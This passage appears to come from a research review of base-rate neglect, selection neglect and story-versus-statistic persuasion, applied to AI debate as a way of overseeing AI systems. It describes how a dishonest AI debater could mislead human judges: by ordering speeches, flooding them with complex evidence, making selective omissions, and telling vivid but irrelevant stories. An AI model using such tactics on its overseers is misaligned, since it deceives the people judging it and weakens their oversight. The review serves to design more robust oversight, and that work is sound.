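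Later results were weaker than those of Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007). In *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?*, McNair and Feeney (2014) wrote causal and ordinary versions of 16 problems and gave eight problems to each of 64 people, who did a second task at the same time. The causal versions produced no more correct answers, though there was some sign of less base-rate neglect. Two further experiments without the second task did find an improvement, but fewer people answered correctly than in Krynski and Tenenbaum's study. Many of Krynski and Tenenbaum's participants were MIT students, and McNair and Feeney suggest that populations may differ in how accurately they reason about statistics.

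They also point out that the two groups in the harder mammogram problem had received different statistics, so the cause may not have been the only thing that helped. In their own experiments, both groups received the same statistics.

In the audit, the honest debater could apply this lesson by explaining why the alarm flagged 49 honest payments. For instance, it might react to any invoice from a new supplier. The number would not change, but the judge would have a reason to expect honest payments among the flagged ones. This only works if there is a true explanation to give, and a dishonest debater can also invent causes.

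### Does the effect generalise?

Jonathan Koehler argued in a 1996 review that psychologists had overstated base-rate neglect, and that people nearly always use base rates to some extent, which varies with the task. The classic results are compatible with this. Even in the engineers and lawyers experiment, the difference between 50% and 55% was statistically significant, and the median answer to the motor problem was nearly correct. Partial neglect can still make an honest debater lose, however, because the debater needs the judge's confidence to pass a threshold.

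Most demonstrations of base-rate neglect use rare conditions and fairly accurate tests, as the mammogram problem does, so the effect might not generalize. Stengård, Juslin and colleagues tested a much wider range of problems in 2022 and still found it. Participants differed greatly, from those who almost entirely ignored the base rate to those who took nearly full account of it.

If half the judges in the audit had a prior weight of 0 and the other half had a weight of 1, the honest debater would win half the votes, but it would win none if every judge had the average weight of one half. To predict the training signal, researchers would therefore need to measure each judge's weight.

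Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, challenged the experiments on other grounds. They argued that nobody can tell whether the mind has a procedure for Bayesian reasoning without specifying the format of information the procedure works on, and that the natural format is a count of cases. One of their problems stated that 1% of women have breast cancer, that 80% of those women test positive, and that 9.6% of other women do too. It asked how likely a woman who tests positive is to have breast cancer. McNair and Feeney report that most answers to this percentage version were between 70% and 90%, when the correct answer was 7.8%.

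In natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of these test positive, along with 95 of the other 990. The reader only has to see that 8 of the 103 positive tests come from women with cancer. McDowell and Jacobs combined two decades of such experiments in a 2017 meta-analysis. On average, about 4% of people solved the problems when given probabilities and about 24% when given natural frequencies, so about three quarters still failed with the counts in front of them. Some courses now train people to translate percentages into counts themselves.

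Natural frequencies help partly because they remove the step where people go wrong, which is weighting the base rate. The counts of 8 and 95 already reflect how rare cancer is. The honest debater in the audit gets the same advantage by saying that 18 of the 67 flagged payments were fraudulent. But the opponent can reply with another true count, that the alarm caught 18 of the 20 frauds, and the judge may still confuse the two proportions.

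### Estimating a person's prior weight

Researchers estimate a prior weight by collecting answers to several problems, converting each answer to log odds and fitting Grether's model to all of them. The prior weight β is how much the log odds of the answer change when the log odds of the base rate increase by one and the evidence stays the same.

In the audit, the judge who halves the weight of the base rate and the judge who overrates the alarm both answered 72%. A second question is enough to tell them apart. Suppose we ask them about the same alarm in a company where 20% of transactions are fraudulent. The correct answer is 82%, but the first judge says 90% and the second says 97%. The prior odds are 12.25 times higher than in the audit. The first judge's odds rise by a factor of only 3.5, the square root of 12.25, so β is one half. The second judge's odds rise by the full 12.25, so β is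 1 and the error must lie in the weight on the alarm.

Unlike the cab problem on its own, the engineer-lawyer problem can support an estimate of this kind, because Kahneman and Tversky varied the base rate while keeping the descriptions the same.

The weight that participants gave to base rates varied across experiments. It was about 0.12 in the engineers and lawyers problem, and the two recent averages from the audit example were 0.45 and 0.68. In the motor problem, participants came close to the answer that a weight of 1 would produce. Only this last result reaches the 0.74 needed in the audit example, and the motor problem was designed to make the base rate seem relevant.

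### Recent evidence and the last speech

In a debate, the judge receives information over several turns. A judge who gives too little weight to the prior at each turn will repeatedly discount the earliest evidence, because the conclusion from one turn becomes the prior for the next.

Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, tested this with beads. Participants saw two boxes, one with mostly blue beads and one with mostly green, and a computer secretly picked one at random. They then saw eight beads drawn from it, one at a time, and gave a probability for which box it was before the first bead and after each one. The researchers showed the same mix of beads in opposite orders. The order doesn't affect the final probability for a person who follows Bayes' rule, because each bead adds a fixed amount to the log odds.

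Across two online studies with 151 and 116 people, final estimates were higher when most of the beads supporting the right answer came late than when they came early. This effect tended to be larger in people with a lower fitted prior weight. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because all the earlier beads stayed on the screen. Nor could participants have thought the earlier beads were a less relevant kind of information, since all the beads were of the same sort. Ashinoff and colleagues suggest that people discount their existing opinion because they hold it imprecisely. In line with this, participants with lower prior weights gave less consistent answers to identical sequences.

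Participants neglected the prior only mildly at each step. In the first study, about 93% of them had a prior weight above 0.75, and some had weights above 1. But the weight applies again with every new bead. At 0.88, a value the researchers used in their simulations, the first of eight beads has only 41% (0.88⁷) of its original influence by the end.

If we apply the same weight to the audit, and the judge forms a new opinion after every speech, the order of the speeches would decide the winner. Suppose the honest debater states the base rate first, two speeches follow that prove nothing either way, and the dishonest debater ends with the alarm. The base rate then has a weight of 0.88³, or 0.68, and the judge puts the chance of fraud at 56%. If the alarm comes first and the base rate last, the judge arrives at 13%, which is well below the correct 27% but still leads to the right verdict.

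Debates differ from these experiments in that a debater can repeat a base rate, whereas a drawn bead is not repeated. Still, the experiment is a reason for an honest debater to return to the base rate in the last speech, and for the designers of a debate to vary which side speaks last. Ashinoff and colleagues found that the effect of order tended to disappear when the evidence for each side was spread evenly through the sequence, and they recommend interleaving opposing evidence. They also note that people favour recent evidence less when asked for one judgement at the end. Asking a judge for an estimate after each speech, which is a natural way to study a debate, could therefore make the last speech more influential.

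### A second base rate

All the experiments so far concern how common the outcome is, such as fraud or cancer. In *Two base rates, two weights*, A. Y. Shavit proposes that people can also neglect how common the cue is, the sign from which they infer the outcome. Suppose a common symptom occurs in 24 patients, 18 of whom have a disease, and a rare symptom occurs in 8 patients, 6 of whom have the disease. For each symptom, 75% of the patients who have it have the disease. But someone who only notices how often each symptom occurs with the disease has seen 18 cases for the common symptom and 6 for the rare one, and may conclude that the common symptom is the better sign.

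Psychologists who study how people learn such connections have reported this error since about 1980 and call it the cue-density effect. Shavit adds a single equation that gives the two corrections separate weights, so a person could get one right and the other wrong. Nobody has yet tested the central prediction that an experiment can change each weight without changing the other.

If Shavit is right, the form of the question determines whether the second error can affect a verdict. When a judge decides whether one flagged payment is fraudulent or honest, how often the alarm goes off bears equally on both answers, so it cancels out. It would not cancel in a debate about which of two alarms is the better sign of fraud, where a debater could make a weak alarm look impressive by listing the many frauds it caught without mentioning how often it went off.

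### Advice from an AI system

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, studied base-rate neglect in 46 people who received diagnoses from an AI system. Participants read a list of symptoms, chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue fever, saw the system's diagnosis and could then change their answer. They had learned beforehand that colds are the most common human disease and that dengue is very rare, with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Each person judged 60 cases with advice from a model trained on equal numbers of each disease, and 60 with advice from a model trained on far too many dengue cases.

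Before any advice, participants chose dengue about 0.63 times as often as a cold. Von Felten and colleagues took this as a sign that people were not neglecting dengue's base rate. That seems generous, because they had chosen the symptoms for doing little to tell the diseases apart, so anyone who gave dengue's stated rarity its full weight would hardly ever have chosen it. Participants also chose influenza about as often as a cold, which the researchers did interpret as neglect.

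Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth. After advice from the unbalanced model, the odds were twice what they would have been if its advice had had the same effect as the balanced model's. As the trials went on, participants also chose dengue more often before seeing the unbalanced model's advice, as if they had learned to do so from its earlier advice. These exploratory comparisons, from a small sample, suggest that an AI system that misestimates how common things are can worsen the same error in the people it advises, and that a more accurate system can reduce it.

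When the unbalanced model gave correct advice, participants switched to it only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. Many had apparently noticed that the unbalanced model kept diagnosing dengue and started ignoring its advice. Judges might likewise start ignoring a debater who cites base rates in every debate, even in the debates where base rates matter most.

Professional experience may not prevent these errors. Branch and Williams (2022) found that both professionals and lay people overestimated the chance of cancer when they saw results from software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and that base-rate neglect did not fully explain the error.

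### Numbers without an advocate

Participants in these experiments received bare numbers, and nobody answered their doubts or explained what was wrong with the obvious answer. The measured prior weights therefore describe judges before they hear a debate. How much an argument would raise those weights is a separate question. The experiments on relevance and causes give only indirect grounds for optimism, because they changed the problem and left participants to reason alone.

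Bar-Hillel describes one experiment that came a little closer to a debate. In 1976, Lyon and Slovic showed people three arguments about the cab problem: that only the base rate was relevant, that only the witness was, and that both were, which was correct. Half the participants chose the argument that only the witness was relevant.

That result is discouraging, but nobody in the experiment answered the argument for trusting the witness, which is tempting because the witness is right 80% of the time overall. The witness's accuracy varies greatly with the color reported. When the witness says Blue, the cab is Blue 96% of the time, but when the witness says Green, it is Green only 41% of the time. Lyon and Slovic's participants had to work this out for themselves, whereas a debater could explain it in two sentences.

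## Laboratory experiments on how evidence was selected

Unlike base rates, selection matters in every debate, because each debater chooses which facts to show. Judges know this in a general way, but in experiments by psychologists and economists, people who knew that someone had chosen the evidence usually didn't adjust enough for it.

A judge who sees the five successful trials from the earlier example could go wrong in three ways. The judge may not notice that the debater left out other trials, in which case a reminder should be enough. The judge may notice but not know how to correct for the missing trials, and would then need an explanation. Or the judge may know that the five successes prove little but still correct too little, in which case a reminder or an explanation may not help.

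### Evidence that people know is one-sided

According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, an online summary of research on persuasion, a 1980 study by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people a story about the hardships of a woman on welfare. The researchers told some readers that she was typical of welfare recipients, told others that she was atypical, and told a control group neither. Even readers told she was atypical generalised from her to welfare recipients as a whole.

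Something similar happens when a debater tells a vivid story and the opponent truthfully replies that the case is unusual. Hamill and colleagues' readers were told that the case was unusual, but the story still influenced them, and it is unclear why. They may have stopped thinking about the warning, or remembered it without seeing that one atypical person reveals very little about everyone else.

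Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, made it very hard to overlook that evidence was missing. They gave 137 students short summaries of six legal cases. For each case, a student read the background facts alone, with one side's arguments, or with both sides' arguments. The student then predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions repeatedly reminded students with partial information that the jurors had seen more. The arguments added no new facts, and students could easily guess the missing arguments from the background.

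Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and students who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Those who had read both predicted 11.3. Brenner and colleagues later had actors deliver longer arguments for two of the cases on video, and the gap between the one-sided groups was 4.9 votes. With written arguments, the gap for those two cases was 3.6 votes in one experiment and 7.1 in another, so spoken delivery did not clearly widen the gap.

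The bias was largest where both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. This finding is tentative because it rests on only six cases, but it is worrying for debate, where training is supposed to produce two persuasive opponents.

One-sided evidence also made people slightly more confident. The students gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, and these ranges were 10.4 votes wide after they read one side's arguments and 11.1 after they read both. Yet when Brenner and colleagues asked another group who had read one side, 60% expected to be more confident after reading the other. A judge may therefore feel sure of a verdict without having heard enough.

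In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half of the students to rate the unseen arguments as weaker or stronger than the ones they had read, before making a prediction. This question cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average the students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so most of the bias apparently came from not considering that side. Some of the remaining gap may be reasonable, since a strong argument for the plaintiff is some evidence that the plaintiff has the better case.

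### Numbers that never reach the screen

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, used a problem with an exact right answer, which predictions about jurors lack. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate the average of the six. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added others at random if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

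In one round, participants who guessed high saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, which makes them 70 on average, so the best estimate was:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Someone who simply averages the four visible numbers gets 130. The median answer was 120.

A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each missing one. The other participants could have worked out the 70s themselves, but the control group's median answer was 110. In all eight rounds the control group's median was within half a point of the correct answer, so difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain the other group's errors. The 74 people who had to infer the missing numbers did worse on average, although their median answer was also correct in three of the eight rounds.

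Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 means giving the correct answer and 1 means giving the average of the visible numbers. The mean was 0.49, but few people consistently corrected halfway. About half of the participants answered consistently enough for Enke to identify their method, and 87% of them either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. The other half answered erratically, with an average neglect of 0.35.

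Few people in this experiment, therefore, consistently made only part of the correction. The average of one half came mostly from combining people who accounted for the missing numbers with people who ignored them. If judges are similar, a good selection argument might completely change some judges' conclusions and leave others' unchanged.

### What a reminder can do

Enke also tested whether people fail to notice the missing numbers or notice them but can't correct for them. Most could correct for them when asked directly. Given ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% of participants gave the right average.

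In another version, the computer drew eight numbers and showed participants four of them at random. The other four were equally likely to be high or low, so the best estimate treats each as 100. Participants neglected these hidden numbers about as much as they had neglected numbers hidden by selection, so their difficulty can't have been only with the logic of selection. This version also resembles base-rate neglect, since participants ignored what they knew about the numbers in general and relied on the four they saw.

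Participants neglected selection more when the arithmetic was harder. Some saw simple sets such as 130, 130, 130 and 130, and others saw sets such as 150, 104, 148 and 114. Enke compared only rounds in which every missing number had to be a 70, so correcting for the selection was equally easy for both groups. Neglect was lower by 0.2 to 0.3 with the simple numbers. People who were busy with the visible evidence seem to have been less likely to think about what was missing. A dishonest debater could exploit this by giving the judge a lot of complicated evidence.

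The most direct test added an on-screen hint to pay attention to the numbers that the computer had not shown. The hint lowered average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the average in the round above is more than 115, which it is not. A judge with median neglect would estimate 120 without the hint and pick the wrong side, but would estimate 112 with it and pick the right one. The hint would therefore change the majority verdict, even though the average estimate, 116, would still be too high.

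Together, these tests suggest that when the correction is simple, people fail mainly because they don't notice that one is needed. Enke adds that the hint did not eliminate neglect, so some people probably struggled with the correction too. Enke also says that correcting is likely to be much harder outside the laboratory. In the software example, a judge who remembers the unseen trials still has to work out how easily a debater could find five successes among them.

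Experience and disagreement reduced neglect much less than the hint did. Enke had 75 people complete six practice problems. After each pair, they saw the true average and what they would have earned. He found no reduction in neglect. In an earlier set of experiments, participants saw the answers of two other people who had received the same selected information, and could then revise their own. Most kept their original answer, and learning that someone disagrees doesn't tell a judge what information is missing.

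### Advertised winners

Mutual fund companies face the same temptation as debaters, because they can choose which funds to advertise. Suppose a company has 100 funds with independent results, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year by luck alone. The company has a 96% chance of owning at least one fund that has beaten the market five years in a row. An advertisement for that fund would be truthful but would provide almost no evidence of the company's skill.

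Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that companies advertise their better-performing funds. The median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and 100th percentile. In two experiments on how people judge such advertisements, both financial professionals and novice investors treated the advertised results as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection transparent. For a large, well-known company, a simple cue about the wider set of funds was enough to correct the error, although skill at statistical reasoning also made a difference.

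Koehler and Mercer concluded that people tend to ignore the set the evidence came from rather than misunderstand selection. Enke's results agree with this. The professionals' errors suggest that expert judges would need the reminder too.

However, a reminder has to address the right problem. US regulators require fund advertisements that show past returns to warn that past performance doesn't guarantee future results. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) tested such warnings in seven experiments. Participants understood the standard warning, but it didn't stop them from expecting successful funds to keep succeeding. The standard wording doesn't mention how many other funds the company has, which may be why it was less effective than Koehler and Mercer's cue. A debater who only tells the judge to be careful with the opponent's examples may have as little effect.

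### Reading silence

Sometimes a debater's failure to mention something is evidence of selection. Suppose restaurants receive hygiene scores from 1 to 5 and can choose whether to post them. If customers assume that a restaurant with no posted score has a 1, every restaurant with a higher score has a reason to post it. But if customers assume a 3, restaurants with a 1 or a 2 do better by posting nothing.

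In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied selective disclosure with a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs. AI debaters trained on human verdicts could likewise learn which omissions judges overlook.

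Jin and colleagues' result leaves open the possibility that people would learn if they got more feedback than Enke gave. This may not help much in debate, because judges are most needed on questions where nobody can tell them afterwards whether they were right.

Base rates can also make silence harder to interpret. The recent working paper *When Public Signals Backfire* studies partly naive receivers who also see a public signal related to the sender's private information. In its laboratory experiment, senders disclosed less as the public signal became more favourable, and receivers who heard nothing moved their guesses towards the signal. Because the signal discouraged disclosure, it could leave receivers less informed than if they had never seen it. Similarly, a judge who knows that fraud is rare may assume that any details the debaters leave out are innocent, which would make it safer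 for the debater defending a payment to leave out suspicious ones.

### Does an opponent repair the error?

In the restaurant example and in Jin and colleagues' game, nobody else could reveal what the sender had withheld. In a debate, an opponent can show the omitted cases, so that the judge doesn't have to infer them from the rule or from silence. If debate works as hoped, this removes the bias.

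Enke's control group is the best evidence that showing people the missing numbers helps. With those numbers on the screen, selection neglect practically disappeared, because averaging the visible numbers does no harm when none are hidden. But the numbers came from a computer that participants had no reason to distrust, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

Brenner and colleagues' two-sided readers are closer to debate judges, since they read opposing arguments. Their average predictions fell between those of the two one-sided groups. This doesn't show that hearing both sides removed all bias, because Brenner and colleagues used the two-sided predictions as the standard for measuring it. Compared with the jurors' actual votes, the predictions of people who had read both sides were off by an average of 3.6 votes out of 20. The average error was 4.4 votes for people who had read only the plaintiff's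 arguments and 3.6 for those who had read only the defendant's. In the video experiment, it was 4.4 votes with both sides and 4.8 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hearing the other side therefore moved predictions towards the middle without making them much more accurate. Because the task was to predict votes, the results don't show whether people who had read both sides would more often have picked the side that was right.

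An opponent may help more by raising facts the judge would never have asked for. In *Patterns between evidence seeking behaviors, reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Tovissodé, Justwan and Baumgaertner (2026) asked people in the United States to assess an invented nasal spray against COVID-19. Participants could choose from 12 questions, such as what doctors said about the spray or how many of a company's employees had used it and become infected. They saw only the answers to the questions they chose, and they had two further chances to ask for more.

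Among employees who used the spray, 126 became infected and 84 did not, an infection rate of 60%, which on its own makes the spray look useless. Among those who didn't use it, 352 became infected and 88 did not, a rate of 80%, so the full figures favour the spray. Some participants asked only about the users. Those who asked for all four numbers tended to score higher on a test of whether people reconsider an intuitive first answer. A consultant arguing against the spray could count on some judges not asking about the non-users, but an opponent in a debate would have a strong reason to mention them.

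Debaters rarely have time to show everything, though, and two opposing selections don't make a representative sample. In the software example, five successes from one side and five failures from the other cancelled out, although the tool had succeeded in 80 of 100 trials. Enke's participants did well when they saw both kinds of number because the control screen showed them in their true proportions.

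An honest debater who doesn't have the omitted cases can only argue that they exist. The nearest equivalents in these experiments are Enke's hint and Koehler and Mercer's cue, which reduced selection neglect, and the warning that the woman on welfare was atypical, which did not stop readers from generalising. All three came from researchers, and the same point may carry less weight when it comes from an opponent who wants to win. None of these experiments tested that.

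The honest debater may also be tempted to add whatever counterexample is available, but a judge who hears a sound argument about selection followed by a feeble counterexample may be less convinced than one who hears the argument alone. Brown University (2011) described research by the psychologists Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Adam Darlow in which weak evidence for a prediction could make people consider it less likely than if they had received no evidence. One item concerned hybrid and electric cars, with a $250 tax credit as the weak evidence. Such a reaction makes sense if people assume that a speaker would have presented stronger evidence if it existed, but it is a mistake if the speaker simply used whatever evidence was available.

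## Persuasion studies comparing anecdotes with statistics

Persuasion research comes closer to debate than most of the experiments so far, in which participants read the evidence without anyone arguing from it. A typical study compares how much readers are persuaded by two messages that argue for the same conclusion, one using statistics and the other a story about a particular person. On average, the story is not more persuasive, though we might expect it to be if people always gave statistics too little weight.

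### Averages over many studies

Allen and Preiss (1997) pooled 15 investigations in *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* and found that statistics were slightly more persuasive than stories, with a correlation of 0.101. If readers' responses follow a bell curve, a random reader of the statistical message would be more persuaded than a random reader of the story about 56% of the time.

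Later work found that whether statistics or stories persuade more depends on what researchers measure. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015) found that statistics had more influence on readers' beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on their intentions. The researchers suggest that beliefs and attitudes, like statistics, depend mainly on reasoning, whereas intentions depend more on feelings, which stories arouse.

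A debate verdict is closest to a belief, since the judge only has to say which answer is right. That should favour an honest debater with good statistics. But some debates are about what to do, such as where to go on holiday or whether to deploy a new AI system, and the judge's answer may then be more like an intention.

Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers and found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics when readers were emotionally engaged, for instance because the issue involved a severe threat, their health or themselves. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health or it affected other people. These results suggest that the audit is a favourable case for the honest debater, because few judges will feel threatened by someone else's invoices. A debate about whether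 a drug is safe would be less favourable.

These two results don't fully agree. Zebregs and colleagues, writing for designers of health campaigns, found that statistics had a stronger effect on beliefs, while Freling and colleagues list health among the issues where anecdotes persuade more. Perhaps health studies more often measure what people intend to do. Comparing studies can't show whether this is the reason, because studies on different subjects also differ in their messages and participants.

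### Vividness

A story may persuade because it is vivid, and a debater can make almost any argument vivid. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. The vivid messages used pictures, concrete words, sound or personal testimony, and the abstract ones made the same case without them. Vividness shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. Without the most extreme results, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22. At 0.17, a random reader of the vivid message would be more persuaded than a random reader of the abstract one about 55% of the time.

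Only three of the 43 experiments compared statistics with anecdotes or narratives. Two of them measured attitudes and found almost no difference, with effects of 0.12 in favour of the narrative and 0.08 in favour of the statistics. The third measured health-related intentions among 118 Dutch internet users and found a very large effect of 2.22 in favour of the narrative. We would expect this pattern from the two larger meta-analyses, but three experiments are too few to confirm it.

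Blondé and Girandola also describe an earlier pair of experiments in which vivid messages seemed more persuasive to readers than non-vivid ones but did not change their attitudes any more. If the same is true of judges, a judge asked which debater argued better might reward a vivid speech that did not change the judge's own view of the answer. Asking which answer is correct would avoid this problem.

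### A persuasive message can still be undervalued

Most of these studies measure how much a message changes people's views. They have no correct answer to compare the change with, so they can't show that anyone made a mistake.

A statistic can persuade readers more than an anecdote does and still get far too little weight. Suppose readers want to know whether a treatment works for more than half of patients, and at first consider every success rate equally likely. One group reads that a randomly chosen patient recovered. By Bayes' rule, they should now be 75% sure that the treatment works for more than half. Another group reads that 60 out of 100 randomly chosen patients recovered, and should be 98% sure. If the first group ends up 75% sure and the second 80% sure, the statistic was more persuasive, but the second group is still 18 percentage points less sure than it should be.

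But if the second group had read that 3 out of 5 patients recovered, they should have been only 66% sure. The single recovery would then be better evidence than the statistic, so readers would be right to find it more convincing.

The results depend a lot on which story and which statistic the researchers chose. When one study finds anecdotes more persuasive and another finds statistics more persuasive, the anecdotes in the first may have been better evidence. Statistics are slightly more persuasive on average, but that is compatible with people undervaluing them, overvaluing them or weighing them correctly.

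### Choosing the worse treatment

A few experiments come closer to having a right answer. In *Modeling Patient Decision-Making*, Freymuth and Ronan (2004) asked 317 students to imagine that they had a fatal disease and to choose between two invented drugs. In every version of the choice, Fluortrexate worked for 50% of patients and came with a story about a patient whose result was unclear. Tamoxol worked for 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of patients, and came with a story about a patient who either recovered, had an unclear result, or went blind and lost the ability to walk.

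The table gives the share of students who chose Tamoxol. Each figure comes from 24 to 28 students.

| Pat's result | Tamoxol works for 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 78% | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| Unclear | 29% | 69% | 81% | 81% |
| Got worse | 7% | 15% | 43% | 39% |

When a patient named Pat recovered on a drug that worked for 30% of patients, most students chose it over one that worked for 50%. When Pat got worse on a drug that worked for 90%, most rejected it. But a drug that works for 30% of patients will still produce many recoveries like Pat's, and one that works for 90% will still fail some patients. If the 30% came from 100 patients, adding Pat's recovery would raise it only to 30.7%.

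The students may have had reason to doubt the percentages, as a debate judge might, but they had no better reason to trust the stories. They did use the percentages when neither story had a clear ending, so an honest debater may get the judge to consider the base rate by showing that the opponent's story is inconclusive.

This experiment met all the conditions that Freling and colleagues associate with strong anecdotes: a severe threat, a health issue and a hypothetical choice that affected the participants themselves. It shows how badly people can neglect a statistic under those conditions, but it is a poor guide to how they would judge a dispute that lacks them, such as one about invoices.

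### A story about the wrong company

*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) reports an experiment in which people should have given a story no weight. In it, 1,500 participants estimated what share of analysts had a positive view of each of four invented companies. Every share from 0 to 100% was equally likely, so the best first guess was 50%. Participants then saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a paragraph praising or criticising the company, for example for the quality of its managers. Finally, they learned whether the analyst had been talking about this company or a different one.

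If it was a different company, the right answer was 50% again. After a bare verdict, participants' estimates were off by an average of 1.3 percentage points in the direction of the verdict. After a verdict with a story, they were off by 4.2 points. Participants had passed a test on the rules, and in a follow-up experiment the effect remained even when people knew before reading the story that it was about another company. Participants were also more confident but less accurate after stories than after bare verdicts. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them.

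The dishonest debater's story in the audit is of this kind, because the empty office belonged to a different transaction. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett's readers, who generalised from a woman they knew to be atypical, may have made a similar error. But Musolff and colleagues' participants corrected for most of the story's influence. A judge who puts the chance of fraud at 31% when it should be 27% will still reach the right verdict. An error of this size changes the verdict only when the judge's estimate is already close to 50%.

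The error could be larger in a debate, because Musolff and colleagues used short, general stories about fictional companies. They also told participants themselves that a story was irrelevant, whereas in a debate an opponent would have to say so. But when the researchers replaced the praise and criticism with more neutral descriptions, the extra influence of stories fell to 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. This suggests that the judgement in a story has more influence than its details, so a debate could have a rule that debaters describe a case without commenting on it.

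The bare verdict in this experiment was one analyst's opinion, and the experiment did not compare the story with a summary of many cases. The results therefore show that people give stories too much weight, which is a different error from giving statistics too little weight. Either error can lose the honest debater a vote.

### What people remember a day later

A judge in a long debate may also forget a statistic sooner than a story. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, asked 985 people about three invented products and offered money for accurate answers. Participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive, starting from 50%. For one product, they read a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another, they read about a single review, with several sentences on the customer's experience,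 such as stale fish and a rude waiter. They received no information about the third.

A story in this design can be as informative as a statistic. If a product has very many reviews, 4 positive reviews out of 13 and a single negative review both justify an estimate that about 33% of all its reviews are positive.

Right after reading the statistics, participants moved their estimates by 20.6 percentage points on average, close to the 22.0 that Bayes' rule called for. Stories moved estimates by 18.3 points, and the correct shift was 18.7 if we count only the review's verdict and ignore its details. Participants used the statistics much better than people did in the base-rate experiments, probably because they saw no case evidence about the same product alongside the statistic.

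One day later, the statistics moved estimates by only 5.6 points, while the stories moved them by 12.3. When asked what they remembered, 61% of participants correctly recalled that they had read a story and whether it was positive or negative, but only 27% could do the same for a statistic, and 7% recalled the exact figures. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the published version, reports that the influence of statistics faded by 73% in a day and that of stories by 32%.

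Suppose a judge hears a statistic from the honest debater and a story from the opponent, and the two effects add up. The judge would lean towards the statistic by 2.3 points at first, but towards the story by 6.7 points a day later. The honest debater would therefore win an immediate vote but lose one held the next day.

Most debates end in less than a day, and a judge with a transcript can look up a statistic. Graeber and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted writing the information down, so their results apply to judges who rely on memory. Long debates could still be a problem, because the gap between stories and statistics grew as the researchers raised the number of products from one to three to six. They attribute this to interference between similar memories. Statistics are easy to mix up because they resemble one another, whereas a detail such as stale fish is distinctive. A transcript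 full of percentages about different things might have the same effect on a judge who reads it once.

Graeber and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they asked participants to imagine a typical review while reading a statistic, the statistic had the same influence at first, but more of that influence remained the next day. An honest debater in the audit could similarly describe a typical false alarm when giving the figure of 49 out of 67. Musolff and colleagues' results suggest caution, because a description can also influence a judge more than it should, so describing a case is safest when it really is typical.

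### Facts as a means of persuasion

AI systems persuade people mostly by giving them facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. They randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or providing facts and evidence. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the instruction to provide facts moved them by 10.6. None of the other instructions, including storytelling, beat the basic one by more than 1.4 points.

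Models tended to persuade more people under instructions that led them to make more checkable claims (the correlation was 0.76, with very large uncertainty). When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. Telling a model to make facts up didn't make it more persuasive, and conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

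The advantage of facts may depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to newer models arguing about two American political issues. In their first experiment, the instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. It gave no overall advantage across the four models.

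*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. The 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI systems still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while a debater typically took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI system to about the same length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

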